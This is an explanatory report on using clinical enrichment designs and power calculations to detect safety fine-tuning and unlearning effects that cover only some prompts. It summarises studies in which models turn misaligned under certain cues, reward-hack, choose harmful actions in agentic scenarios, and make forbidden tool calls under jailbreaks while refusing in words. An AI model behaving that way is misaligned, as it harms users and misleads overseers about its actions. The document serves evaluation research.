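# Enrichment designs for detecting safety interventions whose effect covers only some behaviours

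## What is an enrichment design, and how does it carry over to language models?

In an enrichment design, researchers first select the subjects most likely to show an effect, then run a controlled comparison on them. Clinical researchers use these designs when a drug helps only some patients with a disease. Developers of language models face a similar problem when safety training changes a model's answers to only a few prompts.

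Suppose a model misbehaves in half of its runs on each of 200 prompts, and its developers train it further to stop this. On 10 of the prompts, misbehaviour falls from 50% of runs to 10%, a reduction of four-fifths. On the other 190, nothing changes. The average over all 200 prompts therefore falls from 50% to 48%. Someone who sees only that average will probably conclude, wrongly, that the training did next to nothing or that it made the model very slightly safer on every prompt.

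### Units, effects and power

The unit of a study is the thing that receives the intervention or the control, such as a patient in a drug trial. In the example, the unit is a prompt. This uses the term loosely, because the training changes the model, not the prompt, but the question is which prompts now get different answers, so prompts play the role of patients. Units can also be model variants, which are versions of one model that differ in size, earlier fine-tuning, checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) or training seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training).

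The intervention here is either safety fine-tuning, which is further training to reduce an unwanted behaviour, or unlearning, which is further training to remove specified knowledge or abilities. Its effect on a prompt is the model's misbehaviour rate without the intervention minus its rate with it. In the example, the effect is 40 points on 10 prompts and zero on the rest. Those 10 prompts are the responsive subset, the units on which the intervention truly changes behaviour. Evaluators cannot observe these rates directly, so they estimate each one as the share of many reruns that show misbehaviour. A rerun is a fresh sampled answer from the same model to the same prompt.

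Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) illustrates how small a change ordinary test sets can detect. Kaplan put 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, to small open models before and after fine-tuning. When a model gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 points. When the rate was about 85% or 63%, the change had to be between 6.5 and 11 points for the same chance of detection. A drop of 2 points is smaller than any of these, though a test with enough questions could detect it.

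A paired comparison compares the model with and without the intervention on the same unit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. The two models usually do worse on the same questions, and subtracting one score from the other on each question removes that shared variation. In Miller's worked case, this reduces the variance of the estimate by a third. In the running example, every prompt starts at the same 50%, so there is no shared variation to remove and pairing doesn't make the average more precise. But pairing does give a separate estimate of the effect for each prompt, which an evaluator needs to find the ten.

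### The two stages

The evaluator searches for the ten in a screening stage, running all 200 prompts several times under both conditions and keeping those on which misbehaviour seems to have dropped. In the confirmation stage, the evaluator runs the kept prompts again and estimates the effect from these new, independent runs alone. Reusing the screening runs would inflate the estimate, because some prompts pass the screen by chance. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of units chosen for an extreme noisy measurement to be less extreme when measured again.

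How much the selection helps depends on the screen's sensitivity, which is the share of responsive units it keeps, and its specificity, which is the share of unresponsive units it drops. A perfect screen keeps only the 10 responsive prompts, so the average effect in the confirmation stage is the full 40 points. A screen with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity keeps 8 responsive prompts and 19 unresponsive ones, and the average effect on those 27 prompts is about 12 points. That is six times the original 2 points and far easier to detect, but most of the selected prompts are still unresponsive. Specificity matters a great deal when responsive units are rare, because even a small share of the unresponsive units can outnumber them.

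### Three kinds of enrichment

The usual definition of enrichment comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) defines enrichment as the "prospective use of any patient characteristic" to select a study population in which a drug effect, if there is one, is easier to detect than in an unselected population. "Prospective" means that investigators fix the selection rule in advance, with a few planned exceptions, rather than search finished results for a subgroup that happened to do well. The comparison is then generally valid for the population they studied.

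This definition covers more than selecting likely responders. The FDA sorts enrichment into three kinds, and each has a rough counterpart in model evaluation.

One kind of enrichment reduces variability. Trial investigators leave out patients whose blood pressure readings swing from visit to visit, or who improve on a placebo before the main trial begins. An evaluator could similarly leave out prompts whose answers are hard to score. The gain may be small. When Kaplan had an AI classifier score the same 600 replies twice, the classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and in the comparisons where Kaplan separated the sources of variability, scoring accounted for only 2 to 16% of it. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. An evaluator could reduce that randomness by selecting prompts with steady answers, but this can backfire. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome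 depends on its rate, and the steadiest prompts include those on which the model almost never misbehaves, where safety training has little left to reduce.

Prognostic enrichment selects patients at high risk of the event that the drug is meant to prevent. If a drug halves mortality, it lowers a 10% death rate by 5 points and a 1% death rate by half a point, and the first change is much easier to detect. The counterpart for language models is to select prompts on which the unmodified model often misbehaves, which requires running only that model. This would be worth doing on many safety tests. For example, one of Kaplan's models refused 87% of a set of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so there were few requests on which it could improve. Selecting prompts this way doesn't help in the running example, because all 200 prompts have the same starting rate.

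Predictive enrichment selects patients who are more likely than others to respond to the treatment. Trials of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, for instance, admitted patients whose tumours had unusually many copies of the receptor the drug binds. Similarly, an evaluator who knows what was in the fine-tuning data can use the intervention's mechanism to predict which prompts it will affect, and select prompts that resemble the training examples or, for unlearning, questions on the removed subject. The FDA also recognises empiric strategies, in which investigators select patients for an observed response without knowing what causes it. The screening stage described above is empiric. Predictive enrichment is the only one of the three kinds that can separate the 10 prompts from the 190.

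### What takes the place of randomisation

A patient cannot both take a drug and go without it at the same time, so a trial usually compares different people. Random allocation ensures that the two groups differ only by chance, even in traits that nobody measured. Trials that select their patients first still need randomisation. In one trial that the FDA describes, investigators took patients with severe hypertension who had not responded to a three-drug regimen and randomised them either to a new drug, captopril, or back to the regimen that had failed. About a quarter of those put back on the old regimen responded to it this time. If every patient had switched to captopril, the investigators could have credited the new drug with improvements that would have happened anyway.

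With a language model, the evaluator can run every prompt both with and without the intervention, so there is no need to allocate prompts to conditions. The comparison relies instead on independent sampling. Each answer is generated in a new conversation, and the model keeps no memory of earlier runs. If the two conditions are otherwise the same, the observed difference on a prompt differs from the true effect only through sampling chance. The captopril lesson still applies in one respect, which is that the confirmation stage needs new runs of both the unmodified and the modified model. Otherwise the results could be biased, because the screen may have favoured prompts on which the unmodified model happened to do badly.

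It is easy to fail to keep everything else the same. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model on different server instances differed by up to about 3 points, more than the average effect in the running example. Running both conditions on the same server, with the same sampling settings and scorer, guards against this. Kaplan also used a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. On questions about self-interest, 2 of 40 comparisons gave a 95% interval that excluded zero, about as many as expected by chance.

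The n-of-1 trial in medicine is similar to this arrangement. One patient alternates between treatment and control over successive periods, which suits treatments whose effects wear off. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) points out that reversal is often impossible in psychology and education, because people cannot easily forget a skill they have learned. Fine-tuning also has lasting effects, but developers can save the checkpoint from before the training and return to it.

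Copying gives both conditions an identical starting point, but fine-tuning still involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. Two models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds will therefore behave somewhat differently, which is called training-run variation. Evaluators can rerun a single fine-tuned checkpoint to measure how it differs from its parent as precisely as they like, but this doesn't show that the recipe would produce the same difference again.

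How much this matters varies. Kaplan repeated one fine-tuning run with a new seed and measured almost the same shift, 12.4 points against 12.1. Seeds mattered more in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, where Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers from 75 different seeds and applied unlearning methods to each. For most methods, results varied more between trained models than between repeated unlearning runs on the same model, so repeating the unlearning on one model could not substitute for training several. The paper also reports the same problem in smaller experiments with language models.

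### What rests on published practice

Paired comparison is the best-supported part of this scheme. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends it for general use, as does Miller. But *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers who calculate how many questions they need rarely correct for pairing, even when both models answer the same prompts. Language model evaluation has also adopted some practices from clinical trials. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tests a safety instruction for medical chatbots with a paired design and a primary analysis specified in advance, and takes its reporting principles from guidelines for medical AI studies.

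The enrichment step comes from clinical statistics. Four searches of preprints and one of the wider web, in October 2026, found no study that applies enrichment designs by name to safety fine-tuning or unlearning. Clinical researchers have run trials that treat everyone first and then randomise the responders since 1975, but Lehert (2026), in *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials*, describes a continuing disagreement over whether this design increases statistical power.

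Two pieces of work on language models use something close to an enrichment design, though neither calls it that. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap way for customers to notice that a provider has altered a model. The method looks for prompts on which the model's most likely first words are almost tied, so that a tiny change in its parameters can change which word is most likely. The first stage sends each candidate prompt three times, with randomness set to its minimum, and keeps those that still produce more than one answer. The second stage monitors only the kept prompts, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods. The method selects prompts that are sensitive to any change in the model, so a detected change may have nothing to do with safety.

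Kaplan's study is a closer match, although its fine-tuning was deliberately harmful. A preliminary run put 47 questions on seven dimensions of behaviour to a model trained on bad medical advice. Acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points overall, which was within the noise, but two dimensions seemed to fall much further. The model's restraint about acquiring resources for itself dropped by about 18 points, and its acceptance of human oversight by about 16. Kaplan selected these two dimensions, rather than single prompts, for a second test, with a model trained on correct advice as the control. This test used new questions, which made it harder to pass than a rerun of the old ones. The drop in restraint held up at 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. The drop in acceptance of oversight shrank to less than 3 points, and Kaplan treats it as no more than suggestive.

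## How uneven are the effects of safety fine-tuning and unlearning?

An average fall of 2 points in misbehaviour can come from three patterns. In a concentrated effect, as in the running example, misbehaviour falls a lot on a few prompts and stays the same on the rest. In a diffuse effect, it falls slightly on every prompt, say from 50% to 48%. In a mixed effect, it falls on some prompts and rises on others. For example, a 14-point fall on half of the prompts and a 10-point rise on the other half give an average fall of 2 points.

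Selecting prompts helps when the effect is concentrated, but gains nothing when it is diffuse, because all prompts respond equally. When the effect is mixed, selection can mislead, because the screen drops the prompts on which the training did harm.

An evaluator needs several answers per prompt in each condition to tell the patterns apart. Suppose each of the 200 prompts produces misbehaviour half the time, both before and after training. With one answer from each model, a prompt has a one-in-four chance of getting a bad answer before training and a good one after, and the same chance of the reverse. About 50 prompts would therefore seem to improve and about 50 would seem to get worse, even though training had no effect on any of them.

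Many evaluators avoid this noise by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. The model then gives its most likely answer nearly every time. But this can make a uniform effect look concentrated. Suppose each prompt has one bad answer and one good one, and training lowers the probability of the bad answer by 20 percentage points everywhere. The observed answer changes from bad to good on a prompt where that probability falls from 60% to 40%, but stays bad on one where it falls from 90% to 70%, so the training seems to have affected only the first prompt.

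A study with few answers per prompt can still compare groups of prompts, because the noise averages out over a large group. Most of the evidence on language models comes from such studies. They can show that an intervention works better on some kinds of prompt than on others, but they rarely show which individual prompts it works on.

### Safety training that works on ordinary prompts only

Some of the best evidence of unevenness comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies: diluting the bad training data with harmless data, training the model on harmless data afterwards, and adding a prompt to the bad data that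 presents the behaviour as acceptable (inoculation prompting). All three reduced or eliminated misalignment on the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but with each of them it reappeared when prompts resembled the bad training data.

In one dilution experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. They trained three models with different seeds on each mixture and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. They then repeated the questions with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. With this prompt, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure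 code made up only 20% of the mixture. Each rate is based on about 2,400 answers, so sampling noise can't explain the gap.

The differences were smaller after the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. This model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions mentioned the sea, seafood or fishing, it gave misaligned answers to three of them 4.3%, 1.4% and 8.7% of the time. The 1.4% is a handful of answers at most, so the result on that question is weak evidence on its own.

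Of the three remedies, training on harmless data afterwards most resembles ordinary safety fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues first trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. The models could then pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained coding cues.

This is the reverse of a concentrated effect. The remedies work on most prompts and fall short on a small group, although they often lower misalignment there too. The average therefore overstates the effect on the small group, whereas in the running example it understates it. An evaluator could use the same kind of selection to look for such failures, by choosing prompts that resemble the harmful data instead of prompts that are likely to improve.

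Anthropic found a similar gap in a study published in November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied safety training based on human feedback to a model that had become misaligned through reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring of a training task. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reports that this training failed to prevent misalignment when the model moved from chat to agentic settings, in which it acts through tools. Dubiński and colleagues call the result conditional misalignment, meaning that the model behaved well except in certain contexts. The training seems to have helped in chat but not in agentic tasks, though neither account gives rates, so it may have had a smaller effect in agentic tasks rather than none.

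Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a separate study in which researchers put models in scenarios that left them no harmless way to reach their goals. The models consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail, and Anthropic concluded that current safety training doesn't reliably prevent this. Testing finished models can show where a problem remains, but measuring how much safety training helped requires comparing them with the same models before that training.

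### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agentic model can refuse a request and carry it out in the same conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often six leading models did this in February 2026. The researchers gave each model mock tools in six regulated fields, such as pharmacy, finance and law, and asked it for data it should not retrieve. Each field had seven scenarios in two wordings, and most scenarios used a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around safety training. The researchers ran every prompt with each of three system prompts: a neutral one, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. Including control scenarios, they collected 17,420 usable results for about $120.

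Even with the system prompt that stressed safety, models made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message in 219 cases. The rate varied widely between models. With the prompt that encouraged tools, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79% of the conversations in which it refused (211 of 266), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases the model may have looked up the data and then declined to pass it on, but in a real system the forbidden query would already have run.

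These results show that safe text doesn't guarantee safe tool calls. We can't tell from them what safety training contributed to the gap, because the study didn't include models from before that training. Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that safety training mainly rewards safe text and so improves tool calls less.

The study does allow a direct comparison between the neutral system prompt and the one that stressed safety. With the safety prompt, the share of conversations without a forbidden call rose for all six models, from 80% to 95% for Claude, from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2, and by 17 to 37 points for the other four. Every model benefited, as in a diffuse effect, but the gains were large and varied almost threefold, so the result matches none of the three patterns exactly.

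An effect can look mixed because of how safety is measured. The prompt that encouraged tool use made five of the models less safe, as expected, but DeepSeek V3.2's safe share rose from 21% to 50%, mostly because it used tools less. Conversations without tool calls count as safe, and their share rose from 7% to 35%. Among conversations with at least one call, the safe share rose only from 14% to 22%. Tool avoidance also explains much of Claude's lead. With the neutral prompt, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24% of the conversations in which it used a tool.

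For each model and system prompt, the study ran 84 prompts nine times each, three times under each of three monitoring arrangements. Monitoring had no detectable effect on the number of forbidden attempts, so it is reasonable to combine the nine runs. The combined data are plenty for comparing models and also support comparisons between fields, such as the average safe share of 20% in education and 56% in human resources. But a single prompt's rate, based on nine runs, can be off by more than 30 percentage points in either direction, which is too imprecise to identify responsive prompts.

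### Gains on some prompts and losses on others

Fine-tuning can improve a model's behaviour under one rule and damage it under another. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained small agents to respond to changing circumstances. In each simulated scenario, the agent has prepared several actions, such as purchase orders, and then learns that some evidence was wrong or that someone has revoked a permission. It should suspend only the actions that depended on that evidence or permission. A fixed policy defines the right choice for every action.

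Abouzahra fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, using two sets of 3,000 scenarios. The expanded set added features that the original lacked, such as actions with a second source of support. (Abouzahra calls this set "enriched", but this is unrelated to enrichment designs.) Abouzahra trained one copy on the original set and three on the expanded set, using a different system prompt for each of those three.

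On 100 new scenarios, average agreement with the policy rose from 54% before fine-tuning to 79% after fine-tuning on the original set and 88–92% after fine-tuning on the expanded set. The results for individual rules were much less even. The table gives the number of correct choices under each rule, with a range for the three models trained on the expanded set.

| What the agent should do | Cases | Before fine-tuning | Original set | Expanded set |
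|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an action that has lost its authority | 55 | 0 | 13 | 26–41 |
| Keep an action that has independent authority | 18 | 14 | 12 | 6–9 |
| Avoid suspending an action that still has other support | 34 | 34 | 8 | 33–34 |
| Scale back an action for lack of evidence | 14 | 5 | 12 | 9–10 |
| Scale back the last action in a forbidden combination | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0–3 |

The effect is mixed, and an evaluation would miss this if it tested only whether the agent suspends actions, where there was a clear benefit, or only forbidden combinations, where there was harm. The harm was greater on another 100 scenarios, where correct choices on forbidden combinations fell from 15 of 21 to none with the original training set, and to between 0 and 6 with the expanded set. Neither set contained such combinations.

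Some losses in the table don't reflect a lost skill, though. Before fine-tuning, the agent suspended only 6 of the 188 actions it should have suspended. It left every supported action alone because it hardly ever suspended anything.

The study used temperature zero and a single answer per decision. A fall from 15 of 21 to none is too large for the choice of scenarios to explain, but Abouzahra trained each of the four models only once and ran the original model at lower numerical precision than the fine-tuned ones. One failure also appeared in two earlier models, which were trained on part of the original set with other settings and wrongly suspended 15 and 16 of 34 supported actions.

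A single training run can be quite unrepresentative. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of two small models and ran them on 440 harmful requests. Training on the two standard datasets made the models comply with more of the requests, even though the fine-tuning data were harmless. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced a model that complied with 73% of the requests or 82%, depending on the seed, a net difference of about 40 requests. An evaluator who had trained only one model could easily mistake those requests for a responsive subset. These figures are averages over all the requests, so one can't tell from them whether the loss of safety was diffuse or concentrated.

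The dilution experiment by Dubiński and colleagues gives better-replicated evidence of a mixed effect, and shows it on individual questions. With the coding system prompt, adding harmless data to the mixture reduced misalignment on average, but on some questions it increased misalignment over part of the range. One of these questions asked what the model would want if it could have a single wish. The researchers trained six models instead of three on the mixtures with 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the 95% intervals at the highest and lowest points didn't overlap. With 100 answers from each model, sampling noise and variation between training runs are unlikely to explain the reversal. Its size is less certain, because comparing the two most extreme points probably overstates it.

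Prompting a model to be cautious can also help on some questions and hurt on others. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, a safety instruction for medical chatbots turned 348 of 1,200 paired answers from unsafe to safe and 52 from safe to unsafe. The 52 may reflect chance rather than harm from the instruction, because the main comparison used only one answer per condition. Unsafe answers fell from 49% to 25% overall, and if every question had exactly those rates, about 150 pairs would go from safe to unsafe by chance alone.

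The instruction's effect depended on whether a case was missing information. Unsafe answers fell by 28 points when test results were missing and by 32 when clinical context was missing, but by only about 7 points on complete cases, with an interval that included zero. On those complete cases, the share of correct diagnoses also fell, from 80% to 50%. This loss varied by model, from almost nothing for GPT-5.5 to 58 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

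Opposite effects on different models can almost cancel out in an average. Gringras studied the set-ups in which developers deploy models, rather than safety training, and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. Six models answered up to 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. This gave 60,112 scored answers after exclusions. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to the model in a separate call and combines the results. On 500 questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, map-reduce improved the average score by 0.4 points, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

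The study has one answer to each question in each set-up, nearly always at temperature zero. With 500 questions, chance rarely produces a difference of more than about 6 points, so the two models almost certainly moved in opposite directions. But one answer per question isn't enough to show which questions accounted for the changes.

Some of the change may come from the test rather than the model. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from the sub-questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy items, the models resisted the user's opinion in 34% of answers when given options and 53% when not. On a test of general knowledge, removing the options lowered the score from 85% to 76%. The scoring also differed, because a language model judged the open-ended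 answers while a program scored the multiple-choice ones. An evaluator who finds that safety training works in chat but not in an agentic task should therefore check that both tests use the same question format and scoring.

### Unlearning across items, wordings and repeated answers

Unlearning is meant to be uneven, removing all of the target and nothing else. The early benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and WMDP usually tested this using one answer per question, either the model's most likely answer or its choice from a set of options. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found differences that such tests miss.

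Some items are harder to unlearn than others. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring this difficulty by how much a slight change to the model's parameters shifts its probability of generating an item. A small shift means the item is hard to unlearn. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) derives a score from the model's internal workings before any unlearning. Earlier studies of image classification measured difficulty only after unlearning, and linked it to how strongly a model had memorised an item and how closely the item was entangled with material the model should keep.

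Difficulty scores of this kind could be used to screen items for predictive enrichment. They don't use the outcome of the unlearning, so selecting items on them would not cause regression to the mean in that outcome. They suit cases where the effect is concentrated, with unlearning removing the easy items and leaving the hard ones. But the scores are only predictions, so evaluators need repeated answers about each item before and after unlearning to measure how much the effect varies between items.

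More direct evidence on wording comes from *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), which compares questions used during unlearning with different questions about the same claims. With every unlearning method, error rates were high on the training questions and much lower on the others. The responsive subset therefore consists largely of the exact questions in the training data. A test that reused those questions would suggest that the model had lost the knowledge, when it had mostly stopped giving the answer to one way of asking.

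The effect also depends on the type of question. In the same study, models forgot more on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. Guessing would produce the opposite result, because a model that guesses gets half of true-or-false questions wrong and three-quarters of multiple-choice questions with four options. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that the size of the effect also differed greatly between simple, fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions for four unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

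Both studies also found side effects. Models in the first study made more errors on material they were meant to keep, especially when filling in a blank. Models in the second sometimes refused questions unrelated to the target. Such damage can be hard to see in multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some of the resulting models no longer chose the correct option, which is the usual sign of success on WMDP, but gave malformed replies when they had to write their own answers. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice results could mistake a general loss of ability for the removal of one subject.

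These differences recur across several methods, and in one study across two models, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them. But they are differences between averages over groups of questions, so, as with the safety studies, they don't show which individual questions unlearning failed on.

For single questions, the number of answers matters a great deal. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested unlearned models on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP by sampling many answers to each question. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected leakage score of the most revealing answer among k samples. When each answer either leaks the information or doesn't, this is simply the probability of at least one leak. If a single answer leaks with probability p, then

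leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For example, a question that leaks in 2% of answers has a 73% chance of leaking at least once in 64 answers, while one that leaks in 0.1% has a 6% chance. Both would usually pass a test that samples one answer per question, although the first is 20 times more likely to leak each time someone asks it.

Across almost all settings, leakage rose sharply with the number of samples. Many models that seemed to have forgotten the material had only become less likely to produce it. A single most likely answer was enough to rank the methods, since the order mostly stayed the same with more samples, but it was a poor measure of how much knowledge remained. Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed a method that reduced leakage on TOFU to almost zero, even over 128 samples.

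They recommend about 200 samples per question for stable estimates, many more than most of the safety studies used. With that many, an evaluator could distinguish a question with leaks in 2% of answers from one with leaks in 20%. However, the headline results average over questions, so they show that forgetting is incomplete but give less information about how unevenly the leaks are spread.

Repeated sampling also needs a control. One MUSE question asks which bus route number will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer, 669, appeared among 64 samples for each of three unlearning methods. It also appeared among 64 samples from a model retrained without the material, which may have guessed a nearby number. Leakage is evidence that unlearning failed only when it exceeds the level in such a retrained model.

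Removed material can also return after further training, so a question on which unlearning worked may not stay in the responsive subset.

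## How much power does a concentrated effect cost, and how much does selection win back?

Suppose the evaluator in the running example runs each of the 200 prompts once without the safety training and once with it. A standard test then has about a 7% chance of detecting the 2-point drop, only slightly above its 5% chance of a false alarm if the training did nothing. If the evaluator instead collected all 400 answers from the 10 responsive prompts, the test would almost certainly detect the 40-point drop.

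### Why dilution costs so much

Call one answer from each model to the same prompt a paired run. The number of paired runs that a study needs is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the average effect and σ² is the variance of the difference between the two answers in a paired run. The values of z₁ and z₂ depend on how strict the test is and how much power the evaluator wants. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* uses this formula to check whether a benchmark has enough questions to tell two models apart.

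Now suppose that a share p of the units responds, each with effect d, and the rest don't respond at all. The average effect over all units is pd, while the average over the responsive units is d. If σ² is the same in both groups, the ratio of the two sample sizes is

[σ² / (pd)²] ÷ [σ² / d²] = 1/p²

The share is squared because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Detecting an effect half as large requires half as much noise, which takes four times as many units.

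The other units may respond a little too. If their effect is a fraction h of the effect on the responsive units, the average effect is d × [p + (1 − p)h], and the ratio becomes 1 / [p + (1 − p)h]². Simon and Maitournam worked out this comparison for clinical trials in 2004. The first four rows below come from a table in the FDA guidance based on their analysis, and the last two apply the same formula to smaller shares. Each entry is the number of units an unselected study needs for every unit in a perfectly selected one.

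| Share of units that respond fully | Other units get no effect | Other units get half the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 16 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 100 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 400 | 3.6 |

When the other units get half the effect, the ratio stays below 4, because the average effect stays above half of d. Even a slight effect on the other units removes most of the advantage. In the running example, if the training lowered misbehaviour by 4 points instead of zero on the other 190 prompts, the ratio would fall from 400 to 48.

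Selection also helps little when nearly every unit responds. *Theranostics approach in drug development* calculates that selection reduces the sample size by 36% when 80% of patients have the drug's target, but by only about 10% when 95% have it.

Simon (2007), in *Re-Examination of Study Designs for Early Clinical Trials of Molecularly Targeted Drugs*, considers a trial of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab with 234 patients per arm, enough for 90% power to detect a rise in one-year survival from 67% to 80.5%. If the trial had admitted everyone with metastatic breast cancer, and only the 25% who tested positive for the drug's target had benefited, it would have needed 4,025 patients per arm. If the other patients had benefited half as much, 627 per arm would have been enough.

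The gap is wider for the lung cancer drug gefitinib. Two trials with a total of 2,130 unselected patients found no benefit. About 10% of such patients have a mutation in the gene for the drug's target. Simon calculates that if only they benefit, and their one-year survival rises by 20 percentage points, an unselected trial would need 12,806 patients per arm, compared with 138 for a trial restricted to patients with the mutation. The two trials could therefore easily have missed a large benefit to a tenth of their patients, though a useless drug would also produce a negative result.

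These comparisons count only the patients who enter the trial. To enrol n patients from a responsive share p, investigators must screen about n/p, which reduces the saving. If the treatment has no effect on the other patients, an unselected trial still enrols 1/p times as many patients as a targeted trial screens. But Simon's *Use of Predictive Biomarker Classifiers in the Design of Pivotal Clinical Trials* shows that if the others get half the effect and 10% of patients are responsive, the targeted trial must screen three times as many patients as an unselected trial would enrol.

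Simon also compares two trials that recruit from the same stream of 100 patients a year for 4.27 years. The drug halves the death rate in a quarter of the patients and does nothing for the rest. A trial that takes everyone enrols 427 patients and has a power of 45%. A trial that takes only the responsive quarter enrols just 107 but has a power of 90%. If the drug also cuts the death rate by 20% in the other patients, however, the power of the trial that takes everyone rises to 92.5%, and selection no longer helps. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that investigators who underestimate the effect in the excluded group may lose the gain they expected.

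### Screens that make mistakes

Real screens miss some responsive units and let some unresponsive ones through. Let s be the sensitivity of the screen and q the share of all units that it keeps. If c is the specificity, then

q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Responsive units that pass the screen make up a share ps of the original pool, so they make up ps/q of the units kept. The average effect in the confirmation stage is therefore d × ps/q, compared with pd without selection. Selection multiplies the average effect by s/q, and the required sample shrinks by the square of that:

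confirmation units with selection ÷ units without selection = (q/s)²

The saving depends on the prevalence p only through q, so an evaluator can predict it from the share of units the screen keeps and a reasonable guess at the screen's sensitivity, without knowing how many units respond.

Next, add the cost of screening. Let r be the cost of screening one unit, relative to the cost of one unit in the confirmation stage. Each unit kept requires 1/q units screened, so its total cost is 1 + r/q. Multiplying by the number of confirmation units gives

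total cost with selection ÷ cost without selection = (q/s)² × (1 + r/q) = q(q + r)/s²

Suppose 10% of units respond, the screen has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and screening a unit costs as much as confirming it, so r = 1. The screen keeps 8% of the pool as responsive units and 9% as false positives, so q = 0.17. The confirmation stage needs (0.17/0.8)² = 0.045 times as many units as a design without screening, or about 22 times fewer. The total cost is 0.17 × 1.17 / 0.64 = 0.31 of that design's cost, only about 3 times lower, because most of the money goes on screening.

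An uninformative screen keeps responsive units at the same rate as all the others, so s = q. The confirmation stage then needs the same number of units as before, and the total resources required are 1 + r/q times the original. This is always a loss, and a stricter screen loses more because the evaluator must screen more units for each one kept.

The next table compares several screens when 10% of units respond. All amounts are percentages of what a study without selection would need.

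| Sensitivity | Specificity | Confirmation units | Total cost, r = 1 | Total cost, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 4.5% | 31% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 4% | 26% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 95% | 2.4% | 22% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 70% | 41% | 169% | 47% |
| 30% | 70% (uninformative) | 100% | 433% | 117% |

For the screen in the worked case, halving the false positives reduces the required sample size more than halving the misses does. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* likewise says that targeted trials reduce the number of patients needed by more when the diagnostic test is more specific.

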